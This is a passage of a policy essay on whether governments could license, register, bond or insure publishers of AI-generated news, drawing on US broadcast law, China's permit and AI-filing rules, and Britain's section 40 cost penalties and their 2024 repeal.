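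The two decisions suggest that a shortage of frequencies can justify rules that a shortage of newspapers cannot. Coase had already argued that this distinction made little sense, since newsprint is scarce too. The Federal Communications Commission abandoned its general fairness rule for broadcasters in 1987, partly because the number of stations had grown so much. The Supreme Court has never overruled *Red Lion*, but in 1997 it refused to extend the scarcity argument to the internet.

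European governments have more freedom to license. The European Convention on Human Rights expressly allows states to license "broadcasting, television or cinema enterprises", whether or not frequencies are scarce. It does not mention newspapers or websites, so a government would have to show that licensing them was necessary for a purpose such as protecting people's reputations.

### Is anything scarce in AI publishing?

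Computing power is the obvious candidate for a scarce resource, because only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models and they compete for chips. But using a model to write news is cheap. A site that generated 10,000 articles of 500 words a day would use roughly seven million tokens, the word fragments in which AI companies measure text. At an assumed $2 per million tokens, it would pay $14 a day, compared with about $10,000 to have people read each article for two minutes.

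Computer chips also do not interfere with one another the way radio stations do. If one publisher uses more chips, others may have to pay more or wait longer for them, but their articles still reach readers intact. This is the ordinary scarcity Coase had in mind, and it gives a government no particular reason to decide who may publish.

The small number of dominant models is a more serious concern. If thousands of sites use the same model, they may all repeat its mistakes, and whoever controls the model can influence what they publish. But this resembles Tornillo's argument about newspaper owners, which the court rejected. The argument is also less true of AI than it was of newspapers in 1974, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own equipment.

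Cable television may be a better comparison. In *Turner Broadcasting v FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court held that cable had no shortage of frequencies, but that a cable company controlled the only wire into most subscribers' homes and could cut off other channels. Three years later the court upheld a law requiring these companies to carry local stations. Google is in a somewhat similar position when it puts a generated answer above its search results, because many people will never scroll to the links.

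The comparison between search engines and cable companies has limits, because a reader can switch search engines in seconds, while a cable subscriber could not easily get another connection. Even if judges accepted the comparison, it would support rules for the few companies that control what people see, such as a duty to show links prominently, but not a licence for every small site that uses AI.

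### China's permits, filings and labels

China already licenses online news and requires companies to file AI services with the government before launching them. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, runs both systems.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What they must do | Official figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| News permit, under rules of 2017 | Websites, apps and accounts that provide news to the public | Get a permit; only approved news organisations may do original reporting | 761 permit holders at the end of 2018 |
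| List of approved sources, updated in 2021 | Sites that republish news | Take it only from sources on the list | 1,358 sources |
| AI filing, since August 2023 | Public generative AI services that could influence opinion | Pass a safety assessment and file the service | 302 services by the end of 2024; more than 700 by the end of 2025 |
| Labelling, since September 2025 | AI companies, platforms and users | Add visible labels to generated content and hidden ones to its files | No count of labelled items |

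In practice, a filing works more like a licence than a registration, because a company cannot offer the service until officials accept it. A technical standard issued in 2024 describes the tests. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, including some on threats to "core socialist values". It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a second set of questions, which is meant to stop companies from making a model that refuses everything.

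The labelling rules also put duties on platforms. If a platform finds no hidden label but detects signs of AI, it must warn users that the content may be AI-generated. This covers content whose label was removed before posting, although detection software will miss some of it and wrongly flag some human writing.

The permits have not kept false automated news off the Chinese internet. In spring 2023, police in Gansu province detained a man who had allegedly used ChatGPT to write false reports that a train crash had killed nine people. He posted them through more than 20 accounts on a Baidu platform, where they received over 15,000 clicks. He had no news permit, and ChatGPT is not officially available in China. That same spring, the regulator announced that it had closed 107,000 accounts posing as news organisations or presenters, some of which used AI-generated newsreaders.

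These cases show that people can easily evade the system, but also that the authorities can find and punish them quickly. That ability depends less on permits than on other controls. Chinese platforms must check users' identities and remove what officials object to, and the government blocks many foreign sites. A democracy that copied only the permits would probably get a much weaker system.

Companies have still launched hundreds of AI services under the filing requirement, but it seems to affect what those services tell people. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese models refused to answer more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. The companies' choice of training data may explain part of this, but the official tests also reward refusal.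 There seems to be no independent study of whether the rules have made ordinary Chinese news more accurate.

The permit system also shows how a government can use licensing against good journalism. In 2021 the regulator dropped Caixin, a business news group known for its investigations, from its list of approved sources. Caixin could still publish, but other sites could no longer republish its work. The regulator did not have to prove that any Caixin article was false.

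### A register of owners

A government could instead require publishers only to register their names and addresses. The idea was popular in England after licensing ended. Robertson describes Lewis Maidwell's 1700 proposal for a "register of the press", an official who would record the title of every publication and who printed or sold it, but would not be allowed to read it. Daniel Defoe, the novelist and journalist, wanted to make printers put their names on everything they printed.

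The European Union now has a form of registration. Since August 2025 its Media Freedom Act has required news media to publish their legal name, contact details and owners, and member states to keep databases of media ownership. But the Act defines a media service partly by editorial responsibility, so the owner of a site that nobody edits might claim that the Act does not cover it.

A register would add little for assistants, because it is already public knowledge who runs ChatGPT and Gemini. It would mainly bind the owners of unread sites, such as the few hundred operators behind most of the French ones. Honest owners would register, but others could name a shell company or, as newspapers did with sitting editors, an employee with no assets. They could also run the site from a country without a register.

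Legislators could make evasion harder by forbidding advertising companies to pay a news site until they had checked its owner against the register. Most of the French operators want advertising revenue. An operator might give a regulator a false name but would still need a real bank account to be paid. This would not work on political sites like the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, whose owners did not need advertising revenue.

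Governments can also use registers to find their critics. From 2014 to 2017, Russia required bloggers with more than 3,000 daily readers to register with its media regulator. In 2021, Singapore's regulator cancelled the licence of The Online Citizen, a news site often critical of the government, because it had not fully declared its funding sources. The rule had the reasonable aim of exposing foreign influence, but enforcing it forced the site to close.

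An American register might also be unconstitutional. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, partly because anonymity protects unpopular speakers from retaliation. As a compromise, the government could keep owners' names confidential and release them only when a judge found that someone had a plausible claim. This would resemble the sealed envelope that Swedish printers kept, except that the government would hold the names.

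### Bonds and compulsory insurance

Even when a claimant can identify an owner, the owner may have no money. A security bond is money that a publisher deposits or guarantees before publishing and can lose if it breaks the law. Britain introduced bonds for newspapers in 1819, at £300 in London and £200 elsewhere, to cover fines for seditious or blasphemous libel. In 1830 Parliament raised the amounts and extended the bonds to cover damages won by private individuals. It abolished the bonds in 1869.

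The British bonds were supposed to make publishers responsible, but they also kept poorer people out of publishing. Some radicals ignored the bonds. The *Poor Man's Guardian*, launched in 1831, announced on its front page that it was published contrary to law, and the authorities prosecuted hundreds of people for selling it and similar papers.

Since 2013 Singapore has required an individual licence and a bond of S$50,000, about US$40,000, from websites that regularly report on the country and have at least 50,000 visitors a month there. They must remove prohibited content within 24 hours of an order. The threshold exempts small sites, but a government can use a bond to make a publisher remove true stories as easily as false ones. Under a safer law, a publisher would forfeit the bond only after a court had awarded damages against it.

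The size of the bond is also hard to set. OpenAI would hardly notice $50,000, while a local news site might not earn that much in a year. An operator with fifty automated sites could put them under one company and pay once. Legislators could base the amount on the number of readers or unread articles, but they would then need reliable figures from the operator.

Compulsory insurance would spread the cost of damages. Drivers in most countries must have insurance so that the people they injure can be paid, and news publishers could face a similar duty. The imaginary site with 10,000 items a day could expect to pay about $73,000 a year in damages. An insurer might charge it $100,000, or $60,000 if it installed a filter for accusations against named people. The site would have a financial reason to install the filter before anyone sued.

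To set a price, insurers would also need to know roughly how often automated news defames people, and there is little evidence about that. Verisk, which writes standard policies for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If no company would sell the insurance, requiring publishers to buy it would effectively ban automated news without legislators having openly voted to do so.

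Insurance gives officials less direct control than a bond does, because private companies decide whom to cover. But an insurer has no reason to value an important story that might lead to a lawsuit, and may charge more for political reporting than for celebrity gossip. A government could also privately pressure insurers. The publishers most likely to cause harm would be the least likely to buy insurance, so the law would have to require advertising or hosting companies to check that publishers are covered.

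### Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act

Britain tried to get publishers to join an independent regulator by changing who paid for lawsuits. Leveson had wanted membership to be voluntary but attractive, so Parliament passed section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 alongside the royal charter that set up a system for approving regulators.

In an English libel case, the loser normally pays most of the winner's costs. Under section 40, a publisher that had refused to join an approved regulator would normally have paid both sides' costs, even if it won. A publisher that had joined would normally not have paid the claimant's costs, even if it lost. The reasoning was that an approved regulator had to offer cheap arbitration, so a publisher that joined gave claimants a way to avoid court. Judges could have departed from either rule if they thought it fair.

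Suppose the councillor sued a newspaper over its report, the newspaper won, and each side spent £100,000. Normally the newspaper would recover most of its costs from her. Under section 40 it might have had to pay both sides' costs, £200,000 in total, for defending a true story, unless the judge made an exception.

Section 40 could have no effect until publishers had an approved regulator to join. The Press Recognition Panel, which approves regulators, began work in November 2014. In October 2016 it approved Impress, which mostly represents small independent publishers. A week later the government asked the public whether to bring section 40 into force. National newspapers printed coupons for readers to send in to support repeal. An association of news publishers also challenged the approval of Impress in court and lost.

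In March 2018 the government announced that it would repeal the section, but it did not introduce a bill to do so until November 2023. Opponents of repeal proposed a compromise that would have protected members from costs without penalising anyone else, and the government defeated it. Parliament passed the repeal in May 2024 during the "wash-up", the few days before an election when the main parties agree which bills to rush through. The bill received royal assent on 24 May (Wilkins, 2024, *The Media Act becomes law*), by which time section 40 had been law for eleven years without applying to any case.

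### The arguments over repeal

Opponents of section 40 mainly objected to punishing publishers who had done nothing wrong. Ten organisations warned in the Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ, others urge UK to repeal harsh media law* that the section could force news publishers into state-backed regulation. A rich claimant could also have used the threat of legal costs to stop a small newspaper from publishing a true story. Judges' power to make exceptions would have reduced this danger, but an editor could not have relied on getting an exception when deciding whether to publish.

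Many publishers also distrusted Impress because most of its early funding came from a family charity of Max Mosley, who had won a privacy case against the *News of the World*. Supporters replied that the funding passed through a separate trust and gave Mosley no control.

The UK government's *Assessment of Impacts* also said that publishers were short of money and that press standards had risen since Leveson. It cited the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which most large publishers had joined and which offers arbitration. It foresaw no risks from repeal. That was true in the narrow sense that section 40 had never been in force, but repeal also removed the main incentive to join an approved regulator.

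The Press Recognition Panel makes this objection in its *Annual Report on the Recognition System* (2025), arguing that newspapers can now avoid independent regulation without consequence and that people they harm may have no affordable remedy. The Panel has an interest here, since it has little to do if no regulator seeks its approval. Its *Third Cyclical Review Confirms Impress Continues to Meet Charter Criteria* (2025) describes Impress as still the only regulator it has approved. IPSO wrote in its *News & analysis* that it did not intend to apply for approval.

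Some peers objected to how the repeal had happened. According to Ponsford's *Media Bill passed protecting public service broadcasters and repealing Section 40*, Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat, called it a deal between the Conservatives and newspaper owners. The minister replied that his party had promised repeal in its manifesto, which it had done in both 2017 and 2019. Labour's leaders let the bill through, although one Labour peer denied there was any consensus for it. In its *Annual Report 2024*, IPSO welcomed the end of "an important legal uncertainty".

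Whether IPSO made section 40 unnecessary depends on how well IPSO works. In *Untrusted and unaccountable*, written for the campaign group Hacked Off, Sparkes and Chivers (2026) report that IPSO received over 6,500 complaints in 2025, dismissed 3,785 at the first stage and upheld 53, or less than 1 per cent. The Press Recognition Panel calculates in *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* (2026) that upheld complaints and settlements together came to less than 4 per cent of the total.

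These figures do not prove that IPSO is too lenient, because many people may complain about the same article and some complaints concern matters of taste that no code covers. But they make the government's claim about higher standards hard to accept without further evidence. A fairer test would have independent lawyers review a sample of the rejected complaints.

### Would cost penalties work on automated news?

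Section 40 would not have covered many automated sites. The Act applied to publishers whose news was "written by different authors" and was to some extent "subject to editorial control". A site where one program wrote everything and nobody edited it could have argued that it met neither condition. Legislators who wanted to include such sites would have to define them by what they publish.

Even then, a cost penalty would deter only publishers that expected to be sued and had money to lose, such as Google, OpenAI and established newspapers. An anonymous operator could abandon a website and open another, so the rule would fall most heavily on companies that claimants can already find. Large AI companies might also set up a lenient regulator of their own, as newspapers did several times, unless an outside body had to approve it.

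That body would then have considerable power over news. A government could change the conditions for approval to exclude a regulator whose members annoyed it, and those members' legal costs would rise even though no minister had banned a story. The British charter guards against this by requiring a two-thirds majority in both Houses of Parliament and the Scottish Parliament for any change. This is stronger protection than most licensing laws have, although a simple majority was enough to repeal the penalty that was supposed to make the charter work.

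The compromise that the government defeated in 2024 may suit automated news better than section 40. An automated publisher could earn protection from claimants' costs by naming its owner, offering cheap arbitration and correcting mistakes within a fixed time. Publishers that stayed outside would face the ordinary costs rules, so they would not have to pay a claimant's costs in cases they won. A small site that wanted to be taken seriously might accept the offer, but an operator who never expected to appear in court would have no reason to.
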